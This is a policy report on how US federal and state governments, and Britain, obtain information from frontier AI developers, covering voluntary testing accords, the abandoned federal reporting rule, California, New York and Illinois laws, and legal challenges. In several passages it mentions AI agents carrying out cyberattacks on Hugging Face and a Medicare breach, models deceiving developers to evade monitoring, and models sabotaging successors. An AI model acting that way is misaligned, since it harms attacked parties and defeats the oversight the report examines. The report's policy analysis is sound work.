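On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates. The companies agreed to hire the auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadlines make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has an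 auditor, but they don't give anyone access to the auditor's findings. A federal task force created on 4 October is also due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by early February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised closer scrutiny than the voluntary testing agreements provide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside the company. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

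An evaluator working inside a company could watch how it uses its models before release, which a government tester with a finished model cannot. This would improve the government's routine access to information only if evaluators could report what they see without the company's permission. It also matters who can dismiss them. Amodei seems to agree that a promise is not enough. His second essay, in November, included independent evaluators among his proposed principles for AI legislation, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

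### The case for keeping access voluntary

Voluntary agreements are quick to set up. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations without a permanent legal basis, and the White House wrote its testing framework in two months. The agreements' terms can also change as fast as the models do. CAISI says it drafted its agreements to allow a rapid response to new developments, which is harder with a statute.

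Supporters also argue that companies are more open with a tester that cannot punish them. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. The European Commission failed to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos while American and British testers were working with the company's models. Developers have let CAISI test versions of their models with the safeguards removed, which they might hesitate to show an agency that could fine them. A government could keep this advantage under a mandatory system by separating the testers from the officials who impose penalties, although companies would still worry about what the two groups told each other.

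The third argument is that testers build expertise by working on the newest models, often alongside the developer's engineers, and a new regulator would take years to develop the same skill. However, an institute that needs a company's goodwill to get access to its next model may soften its criticism of the previous one. The Astra results are some reassurance, since the Institute published a finding that was unflattering to OpenAI.

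These benefits depend on the developer's continued consent, and in September they also depended on the White House. The Institute lost early access to Mythos 5.1 despite its long-standing arrangement with Anthropic, and it had no legal power to obtain the model. Even after access resumed, Narayan would not promise that it would last. According to The Indian Express, he was confident that the Institute could test the latest models but said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any arrangement is.

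Voluntary testing is also least reliable when it matters most, because a company has the most to gain from delaying or refusing it when it suspects a serious problem with its model or is racing a competitor to release. The agreements attach no penalty to either. Public embarrassment may deter companies somewhat, but only if the public finds out. In October the British government did not name all the models that the Institute was testing, so outsiders could not tell which ones were missing.

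In mid-October the British government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. This power would help if a company itself decided to refuse testing. It would help less if Washington asked an American developer to refuse, because the developer would then have to choose which government to disobey. Britain could threaten to keep the company out of its market, but a ban would also deprive British users of the model.

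Ministers have not decided how far the rules should go, Breese (2026) reported in October in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, and developers should report incidents quickly. He wants other countries to agree to this at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Meanwhile, he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the Institute's help in evaluating their models, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

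## The US federal reporting rule of 2023 to 2025

Before it came to rely on voluntary agreements, the US government tried to legally require frontier developers to report to it. President Biden ordered this in October 2023. The Commerce Department sent companies a compulsory survey three months later, and in September 2024 it proposed a rule permanently requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. Some states have since created their own reporting requirements, and members of Congress have proposed new federal ones.

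### The order of October 2023

Executive Order 14110 applied to "dual-use foundation models", which were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if filters stopped users from using these abilities.

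Section 4.2 of the order, which GovInfo reproduces, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing such models or showed an intent to. Companies had to report their current and planned training, who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. Until the government had written guidance on testing, a company had to report only the results of tests it had chosen to run, on subjects such as biological weapons, software flaws and self-replication. This left companies free to test less, as Kolt and colleagues feared.

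Owners of large computing clusters had to report where these were and how much computing power they had.

The order relied on the authority of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. Presidents had used the Act routinely. According to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023), Trump used it when COVID-19 struck to restrict exports of medical goods and increase production of essential supplies. Roll Call also described the order as turning voluntary commitments into rules. Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had made those commitments to the White House in July 2023.

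### The proposed rule, step by step

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, published its proposal on 11 September in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal.

A company had to notify the Bureau if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred million billion billion calculations) or planned to do so within six months. The same applied to anyone acquiring a cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, with connections faster than 300 gigabits a second. At its full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Biden's order had set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and the Bureau left these models to a separate survey. The duty covered American companies, including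 their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States, but not, for example, a Chinese company that trained its models in China.

Companies had to email the notice by 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January. The Bureau would then send questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. If the answers were incomplete, the company had 14 days to correct them. If the Bureau wanted clarification, the company had seven days to respond but could ask for more time. Once a company had no more qualifying activities, it had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop sending notices.

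The questions had to cover the subjects in Biden's order, plus other information about safety, reliability and risks to national security. But the Bureau could also have gone beyond this list and asked about training data, architecture or internal use without amending the rule. This would have let it keep up with the technology but made it hard for companies to predict what they would have to disclose.

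The Act prohibits officials from publishing the answers unless the president decides that withholding them is "contrary to the national defense". The Bureau called the information extremely sensitive and asked the public how to collect and store it. The publication ban does not protect the information from theft. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later raised this problem about Trump's voluntary testing framework, warning that concentrating model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

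The proposal would have given officials companies' written answers, but it did not provide for officials to run their own tests to check them. It named no penalty for a company that refused to answer, though it would have become part of survey regulations that do cover penalties.

### One developer's year

Suppose a developer plans to start a training run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations in August, finish it in late November and release the model in mid-December. Also suppose the Bureau sends its questions on the day it receives each notice.

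| Notice | Answers due | Stage of the model | Main new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | 15 May | Training planned | The plans, and how the company will protect the training from intruders |
| 15 July | 14 August | Training about to start | Changes to the plans |
| 15 October | 14 November | Training under way | Who holds the weights, and how they protect them |
| 15 January | 14 February | Already released | Results of red-team tests, and what the company did about them |

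The Bureau would learn of the model four months before training began, which no voluntary arrangement guarantees. But it would get the test results two months after release, because the deadlines followed the calendar instead of the model's development. The proposal did not require a company to report before releasing a model or to wait for the Bureau's response.

The schedule was also too slow for reporting incidents. OpenAI discovered its agents' attack on Hugging Face on 20 July 2026, five days after a notice would have been due under this rule. It might have described the attack in its August answers if the Bureau's questions covered it, but otherwise the next notice would not have been due until October. The Bureau might also have waited until October to learn of the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had recorded by 12 August. That is a month longer than the Australian government actually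 waited.

The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It expected compliance to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. With 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks' work for one person. With five, it would be 1,000 hours each, or about half a full-time job. The Bureau did not show how it calculated the total, and the real burden would have depended on how many questions it asked.

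### What companies and campaigners asked for

According to Winter and Bullock, none of the AI companies that the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea of reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the nature and frequency of the reports and stressed that the government must handle the information securely. Winter and Bullock favour such reports, but their account fits the comments from industry groups, which mostly concerned the reporting schedule. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, supported the Bureau's efforts but asked for reports once or twice a year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) said that the Bureau had not justified quarterly reporting and recommended annual reports.

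An annual report would save some work, but the Bureau could lose much of its advance warning. A company that reported each January and decided in March to start training in May would finish long before its next report. A better rule would base the reporting interval on the typical length of large training runs, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, recommended in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024). The institute also recommended separate reports of significant unexpected developments, which would have helped with incidents like those of 2026.

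In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), the technology policy think tank ITIF objected to the threshold, arguing that some models trained with a lot of computing power could pose little threat, while a smaller, better model could be far more dangerous. ITIF wanted the duty to depend on performance. Winter and Bullock agree that a fixed computing threshold soon goes out of date, and would let an agency update it, as the Bureau could under Biden's order. However, a company can estimate before training how much computing power it will use and can measure performance only afterwards, so a duty based on performance alone could not give the government advance notice. Computing power could trigger the first notice, and performance could then determine how many questions follow.

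ITIF also worried about open-source projects, where it can be hard to tell who owns or possesses a model. This was a small problem in 2024, when, according to the Bureau, the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", but the problem would have grown as open models grew.

Other groups wanted more than the Bureau had proposed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, asked for a confidential channel for employees to report dangers and a registry of large collections of advanced chips. The Bureau could have used both to check a company's answers, because an employee could point out what the company had left out and the registry could reveal a cluster that nobody had reported.

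### What the government collected before the revocation

No company filed a quarterly report under the proposed rule, because it never took effect, but companies did answer the compulsory survey that came before it. Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) recorded that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had announced in January 2024 that the administration was preparing to use the Act in this way. On 29 January, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), officials said that the companies "now must share this information", which shows only that they had a duty to report.

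The proposed rule is better evidence. It states that the Bureau had collected information through a mandatory survey issued on 26 January 2024, and that companies which had already given complete answers need not repeat them. In October 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* stated more specifically that companies "have notified" the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters. *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, also mentions initial responses from major developers and providers of computing power.

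The Bureau of Industry and Security called this exercise a "pilot survey" in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), which is consistent with its being compulsory. The survey took place more than seven months before the rule was proposed, and a proposed rule binds nobody, so the government cannot have collected the information under that rule, as Winter and Bullock write. The official documents support only the conclusion that the government obtained one round of compulsory answers, including test results. The department did not say how many companies had answered, and the Act keeps the answers confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how useful they were.

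The law firm Covington & Burling predicted in December 2024 that the incoming administration would probably halt the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order, then issued another that told officials to immediately review every action taken under Biden's, according to the text in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Winter and Bullock write that the government then abandoned the rule. The revocation cancelled the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act. The new administration could have kept asking companies for reports, because the Bureau's general power to survey industry came from a separate 2012 order.

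### The objection to using the Defense Production Act

Some conservatives objected to the rule's legal basis. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War so that industry could supply what the country needed for its defence, but they argued that whether a commercial chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon is mainly a question of public safety. If the Act covered that, they argued, a president could demand permanent reports from almost any industry that sells to the armed forces, without asking Congress. Trump's use of the Act in the pandemic was closer to its original purpose, since it concerned the supply of goods.

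The Bureau's description of its normal surveys gives this objection some support. Most cover topics such as employment, supply chains, finances and production, and some include "a few non-standard questions". The AI questions, however, were mostly about security and dangerous abilities, and companies would have had to answer them every quarter as long as they were training large models.

In reply, the Bureau could point to the Act's wording, which lets the president require reports "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and study whether industry can support the national defence, defined to include homeland security. The Bureau also connected each kind of information to military supply. Manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI models, so the government needs to know which companies can supply such models. It needs test results because an unreliable model could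 cause fatal accidents in military use. It needs information about security because the armed forces cannot depend on a model that an enemy could disable or manipulate.

These arguments are good reasons to ask who is building models and how well they protect them. The Bureau's case for asking about dangerous abilities is weaker because it justifies a safety report only indirectly. The Bureau argued that the government must prepare the defence industry for adversaries who use AI to develop weapons, and that the answers would show whether the industry needed more investment. The rule never became final, so no court had to decide whether this justification was good enough.

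Critics had another reason to worry about a broad reading, because the same clause of the Act lets the president inspect a company's records and premises and take sworn testimony. The Bureau proposed only written reports, but if the Act covers AI safety, a later president could claim the power to send inspectors to a developer without a formal investigation. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule and urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly. A specific law would remove the doubt about the Bureau's authority, and Congress could use it to limit inspections too.

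### The argument for gathering information early

In April 2026 Winter and Bullock put the legal question aside and defended reporting as policy. Their approach, which they call "radical optionality", is for a government to avoid strict rules for now but build the ability to regulate well if it has to. They start from the possibility that, within ten years, AI will change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, but they expect a technology with major military uses to need some government oversight eventually. Hiring experts and setting up secure ways to test models and share information takes years, so they argue that a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late.

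On this view, reporting should start early so that officials can learn to store and interpret sensitive information while the stakes are low. If they start in an emergency, they will make worse decisions and handle companies' secrets less securely. A government that has collected reports can still decide to do nothing, whereas a licensing system or a ban on research commits it to a policy based on predictions that may be wrong.

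Winter and Bullock claim that the cost to companies is tiny, and that the Bureau's rule would essentially have required about five companies to send one email every few months. This omits the questions that followed each email, for which the Bureau allowed thousands of hours. Still, even 1,000 hours a year is a small expense for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The government would pay more, since it has to protect the answers and hire people who understand them. Winter and Bullock accept this and would have the government spend almost without limit.

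A more serious worry is that light reporting requirements lead to heavier rules. Once an agency has staff, information and a list of companies, it may look for problems that justify using them. Bullock (2026) admits that he cannot rule out abuse, but he and Winter argue that reporting gives an agency little power of its own and that elected politicians can supervise it. Bullock adds that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may be better off with a government that can act competently.

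The federal rule ended too soon to be a good test of this worry. It did not lead to stricter federal rules, but an election explains that better than any restraint by the Bureau. The proposal allowed officials to expand the reporting by adding questions and changing the thresholds. The Bureau also said it wanted the information to decide whether the government needed to act, for example to make sure companies had adequate safeguards. The worry is therefore reasonable, although a government can also act harshly without such reports. In June 2026, when no federal reporting rule existed, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 after another company's researchers had found a flaw. Regular reports might have given officials a better basis for judging how serious the flaw was.

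Winter and Bullock's reliance on elected politicians is less convincing. They count the White House among the overseers, but in the same essay they write that the government appears to be abusing wartime and emergency powers to punish Anthropic. The Defense Production Act would not have protected a company from such abuse, because the president can lift the confidentiality of the company's reports. A law that lets only named agencies see the reports, and only for stated purposes, would offer more protection. It could also require Congress to approve any new duty officials want to add.

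Such a law would also last longer than an executive order. If an agency needs years to build expertise, as Winter and Bullock argue, a programme that the next president can cancel on his first day is poorly suited to building it. But a law would be hard to repeal if the reports turned out to be useless or burdensome, and Winter and Bullock also warn that regulation tends to persist once it exists. Congress could give the reporting duty an expiry date, so that it would have to review what the reports had achieved before renewing the duty.

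## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have adopted reporting duties like those the federal government abandoned. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits under the Illinois law start a year later. All three laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and to send some information to a state office without being asked.

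Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits and a means of shutting models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that offered transparency in place of regulatory control.

### What developers send to California

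SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in the abandoned federal rule. Later rounds of training count towards the total. Some duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters.

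The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.

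The summary is due every three months, but the developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing. The Act does not specify what a summary must contain, so a page concluding that the risk is low might satisfy it. It also gives the office no right to see the assessment behind the summary. A developer can't avoid this duty by not assessing internal use, because its published framework must explain how it does so and it faces a penalty if it doesn't follow the framework.

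The duty to report incidents applies to all frontier developers, whatever their revenue. It covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals model weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

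Only the last type of incident can occur before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not by itself require the developer to tell the state.

An incident report has to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. It is due within 15 days of the event's discovery. When death or serious injury is imminent, notice is due within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which may be the police instead of the Office of Emergency Services.

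This definition is narrow. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a report would have been due only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company in the way the fourth category describes. Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked for recommendations on adding loss-of-control incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack" to the definition, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). This suggests that the governor's advisers doubted the law already covered such incidents.

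A large developer that fails to send a document or report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek in court. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold for large developers. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, though they must also report incidents. The Act also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. It protects employees who work on safety if they report a danger to the attorney general. These employees are the state's best check on the summaries because they may have read the full assessments.

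### What California has received

Outsiders know almost nothing about the reports California has received. The Act exempts them from the state's public records law, and the office's first annual account of incidents, which will be combined and anonymised, is due from 1 January 2027. The office does not have to include the summaries of internal use in that account, so the public may never learn how many the office received or whether anyone found them useful.

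The first account may not reveal much even about incidents. The definition is so narrow that a total of zero could mean either that nothing serious happened or that companies decided nothing qualified. The office could make the figure more informative by also counting reports from members of the public, who can use the same channel.

In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, seeking to hold it responsible for its agents' cyberattacks. Other developers may therefore write their incident reports more cautiously. SB 53 lets the attorney general pass these reports to other authorities, and it has no clause like the one in the EU's AI Act under which an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The state would lose little by adding such a clause and might get franker reports.

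### New York's office and Illinois' auditors

New York has created an office inside its Department of Financial Services to administer the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form on 27 March 2026. The office can make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but California's SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services make rules only to accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's own. New York's office might therefore specify what a summary must contain, or ask for more, without new legislation. A company could challenge any rule that went beyond what the statute allows.

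A large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement includes the company's identity and contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, its ownership. This partly addresses Barnett's worry that a company could train a dangerous model before any official knew the company existed. But the statement only identifies the developer, so a developer that has already filed could begin work on a new model without officials learning anything from the statement about that model's abilities.

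Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must send confidential quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new office and the state's attorney general can each enforce parts of the law. The final version cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). A developer that does not file its statement owes $1,000 a day, a small sum for a frontier developer.

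Illinois requires each large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit the developer's compliance with the law's framework requirements. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

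Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) reported that the developer publishes a redacted audit report and sends copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterward. An audit can establish that a company followed its framework, but a company that follows a weak framework could still get a good report. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers must also register with the state and report incidents. Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, according to Wilson Sonsini.

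| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Covered firms | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Definitions close to California's | Largely as in California, with audits for firms above $500 million in revenue |
| What the state gets | Summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports | Registration and ownership, summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports | Registration, incident reports, copies of the annual audit |
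| Deadlines | Summaries every three months or on the developer's own schedule; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Registration before development or use; summaries every quarter; incidents within 72 hours | An audit every year |
| Confidentiality | Reports exempt from the public records law; only staff who need them see those on internal use | Summaries of internal use confidential | Published audit may omit sensitive parts |
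| Penalties and enforcement | Up to $1 million per violation, through the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not registering | Attorney general only |

### What a useful report on internal use would contain

SB 53 does not specify what makes a good summary of internal use. Charnock and colleagues wrote their proposal partly to fill this gap. They count a model as internal if it does work that shapes the company's own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code or testing other models, even if customers can also use it. This definition is sensible because a model that sabotages its successor is equally dangerous whether or not the public can use it.

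The table sets out their main items. For each, they weigh what an outsider would learn against the harm that disclosure could do.

| Item | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| How internal models relate to public ones and differ in ability | Shows what safety training a model probably had, and any sudden gain in skills such as hacking | Competitors learn of a new model long before its release |
| Scores on tests of coding and AI research | Reveals jumps in a model's ability to automate research | The tests are hard to run reliably, and the best models may soon reach the top scores |
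| Share of computing power spent running internal models | Indicates how fast AI is taking over research | Reveals strategy and may push competitors to speed up |
| Tasks, and how long models work without human direction | Indicates how much damage an accident could do | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism |
| Share of changes to training systems that a human expert reviews | Shows whether errors or sabotage could pass into the next model | Exposes gaps in oversight |
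| Safeguards, and attempts to defeat them | Shows whether monitoring works when a model tries to fool it | Helps attackers, or the model itself, avoid detection |
| Forbidden uses, and who has access | Shows whether an employee could misuse a powerful model | Companies may defend weak rules by pointing to weaker ones elsewhere |

Anthropic has publicly disclosed that, before employees could use Claude Mythos Preview widely, it tested the model for 24 hours for signs that it would act against its developer's intentions. Officials reading this in a summary would want to know what result would have stopped the launch and whether 24 hours was long enough. California's office could ask, but the Act does not require Anthropic to answer.

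Charnock and colleagues leave computing power off their list of four priorities, partly because publishing it could intensify competition. However, the experts who advised Newsom in November recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Disclosing the figure only to the state would help reconcile the two positions, because competitors would not see it. The figure is also one of the easier ones to verify, because a company needs accurate records of its computing power to manage its own costs.

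Quarterly reports could become routine documents that nobody reads. Charnock and colleagues discuss a proposal to make each report's length depend on what has changed. A company whose models had become much more capable would write a full report, while one with no important changes would mostly confirm its last one. Companies would still have to report new uses, even if they thought the risk was the same. This would save work, but it relies on the developer to recognise important changes.

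Some of their reassurances are less convincing. They argue that companies have little incentive to mislead because others can later use a written report against them. But the report deters lying only if someone eventually learns the truth, and with internal models that may take an accident or a whistleblower. They also answer the worry about embarrassing disclosures partly by noting that state laws already require some of them, but this does not show that the laws should.

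METR has provided better evidence that outsiders can check such reports. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment of internal-use risks across several companies. The companies took part voluntarily, so a state that wanted the same scrutiny every year would have to require it.

SB 53 would not necessarily prompt the kind of question about monitoring that might have led OpenAI to find the Medicare breach sooner. It requires only summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, and a company could write an accurate summary without mentioning how often anyone checks its agents' logs.

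### Compelled speech and xAI's lawsuit

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits a government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relied on it in December 2025 when it sued California over a different law, AB 2013. Since January 2026, AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI that is publicly available in the state to post a summary of their training data. The summary must address twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

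The law requires only modest detail. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an illustrator who wonders whether xAI's Grok model was trained on one of her drawings might find a dataset's source and collection period, but the law does not expressly require a list of individual works. An official who wanted to know whether a model was trained on dangerous laboratory protocols might learn just as little.

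xAI argued that the law violated its freedom of speech and would force it to reveal trade secrets. In an order dated 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, as CNA's *xAI loses bid to halt California AI data disclosure law* reported. He did not decide that the law was constitutional, a point that the law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator*.

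xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. At a hearing on 18 November the judges seemed sceptical of its case and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Even if California wins, the ruling will concern only the temporary block, and xAI can keep fighting the law in the lower court.

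The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which introduces a brief supporting AB 2013, argues that transparency helps people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. California could not defend the secret reports under SB 53 that way, because consumers never see them. It would have to show that the reports help officials protect the public.

In other respects a confidential report is easier to defend. It does not make a company deliver the state's message to its own customers, and businesses routinely send governments facts about their taxes, accidents and emissions. But courts can still block a confidential reporting requirement. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit kept in place a block on a California requirement that online businesses write confidential reports on how their services might expose children to harmful material. The court objected that the state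 was making companies give opinions about harmful content and enlisting them to censor it.

The content of a report therefore matters as well as its audience. Dates, amounts of computing power and the number of employees with access to a model are facts about the business, but a company's judgement that its model could cause a catastrophe is closer to an opinion. A summary under SB 53 will contain such judgements. California can argue that they concern weapons, hacking and loss of control, not lawful material that people may want to read. This is a good distinction, but the xAI case will not test it because AB 2013 does not require opinions on risk or confidential reports.

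A US Supreme Court case shows more directly the legal risk of collecting information before an investigation. California used to require charities to give its attorney general the names of their major donors in confidence. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck the rule down because it burdened donors' freedom of association and had brought the state little benefit. The trial court had found no case in which collecting the names before an investigation had helped the attorney general. AI developers have no donors to protect, so the ruling does not decide their case. Still, a state that did not read the reports it collected from developers would have a harder time defending the requirement to file them.

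### Trade secrets and the Monsanto case

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be such property. To register its pesticides for sale, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency data on their health, safety and environmental effects. The company objected to a law that let the agency publish some of this data and use it when considering competitors' applications.

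The Court divided Monsanto's data by the date on which the company had submitted it, because the law had changed twice.

1. Before October 1972, the pesticide law promised no secrecy. Monsanto could not reasonably have expected it, so disclosure took nothing from the company.
2. From then until September 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed that the agency would not disclose them. If the agency broke that guarantee, the government might have to pay.
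3. After September 1978, the law told companies in advance how the agency could use and publish their data. A company that still applied had accepted those terms in return for permission to sell its product.

Applied to AI, the case gives a state considerable freedom to collect information. Monsanto complained that the agency would share its secrets, which destroys their value to the owner. An agency that keeps a report confidential does much less harm to that value. Even where the agency had broken its promise, the remedy was compensation, so the decision did not give companies a general right to withhold data.

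Under the Monsanto ruling, a state that breaks a promise of secrecy may also have to pay compensation. If California later published three years of summaries on internal use, a developer could argue that it had submitted them under the kind of guarantee that Monsanto had after 1972. SB 53 supports this argument by providing for confidential submission and limiting access to staff who need the summaries. Incident reports have weaker protection, because officials may send them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government after they "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets.

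California might try to avoid the problem by announcing now that it will publish future reports. The third part of the *Monsanto* ruling seems to permit this, but Monsanto received government permission in exchange for its data, whereas a developer needs no licence from California to train a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the ordinary right to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for property. A developer would argue the same about the right to sell access to a model. Publishing genuine trade secrets therefore remains legally risky for a state even if it gives plenty of notice, and SB 53 lets companies remove them from the documents they post.

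The ruling is less helpful to a company whose secrets are stolen from a government computer, because courts generally award this kind of compensation only for something the government chose to do. A developer might get nothing after a theft or an accidental leak, so a state's promise of secrecy depends on how well it secures the information.

### Whether states can handle detailed reports

Critics doubt that state offices have the staff or security to use detailed reports on frontier AI. An emergency agency, for example, may have nobody who can judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability is any good. Frontier developers can also pay specialists far more than states usually do.

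California's record supports the security objection to some extent. The dispute over charities' donors revealed that the attorney general's office had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms on its website. That was years ago, and a different office receives AI reports, but a developer could still reasonably ask what has changed before it sends the state a description of its defences.

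The objection is weaker against the present laws than against more demanding ones. A thief would learn little from a short summary, and a state needs few experts to read one. Losing the full list that Charnock and colleagues propose, especially the details of monitoring, would be much more dangerous. A state could limit the danger by having its staff read such documents on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions.

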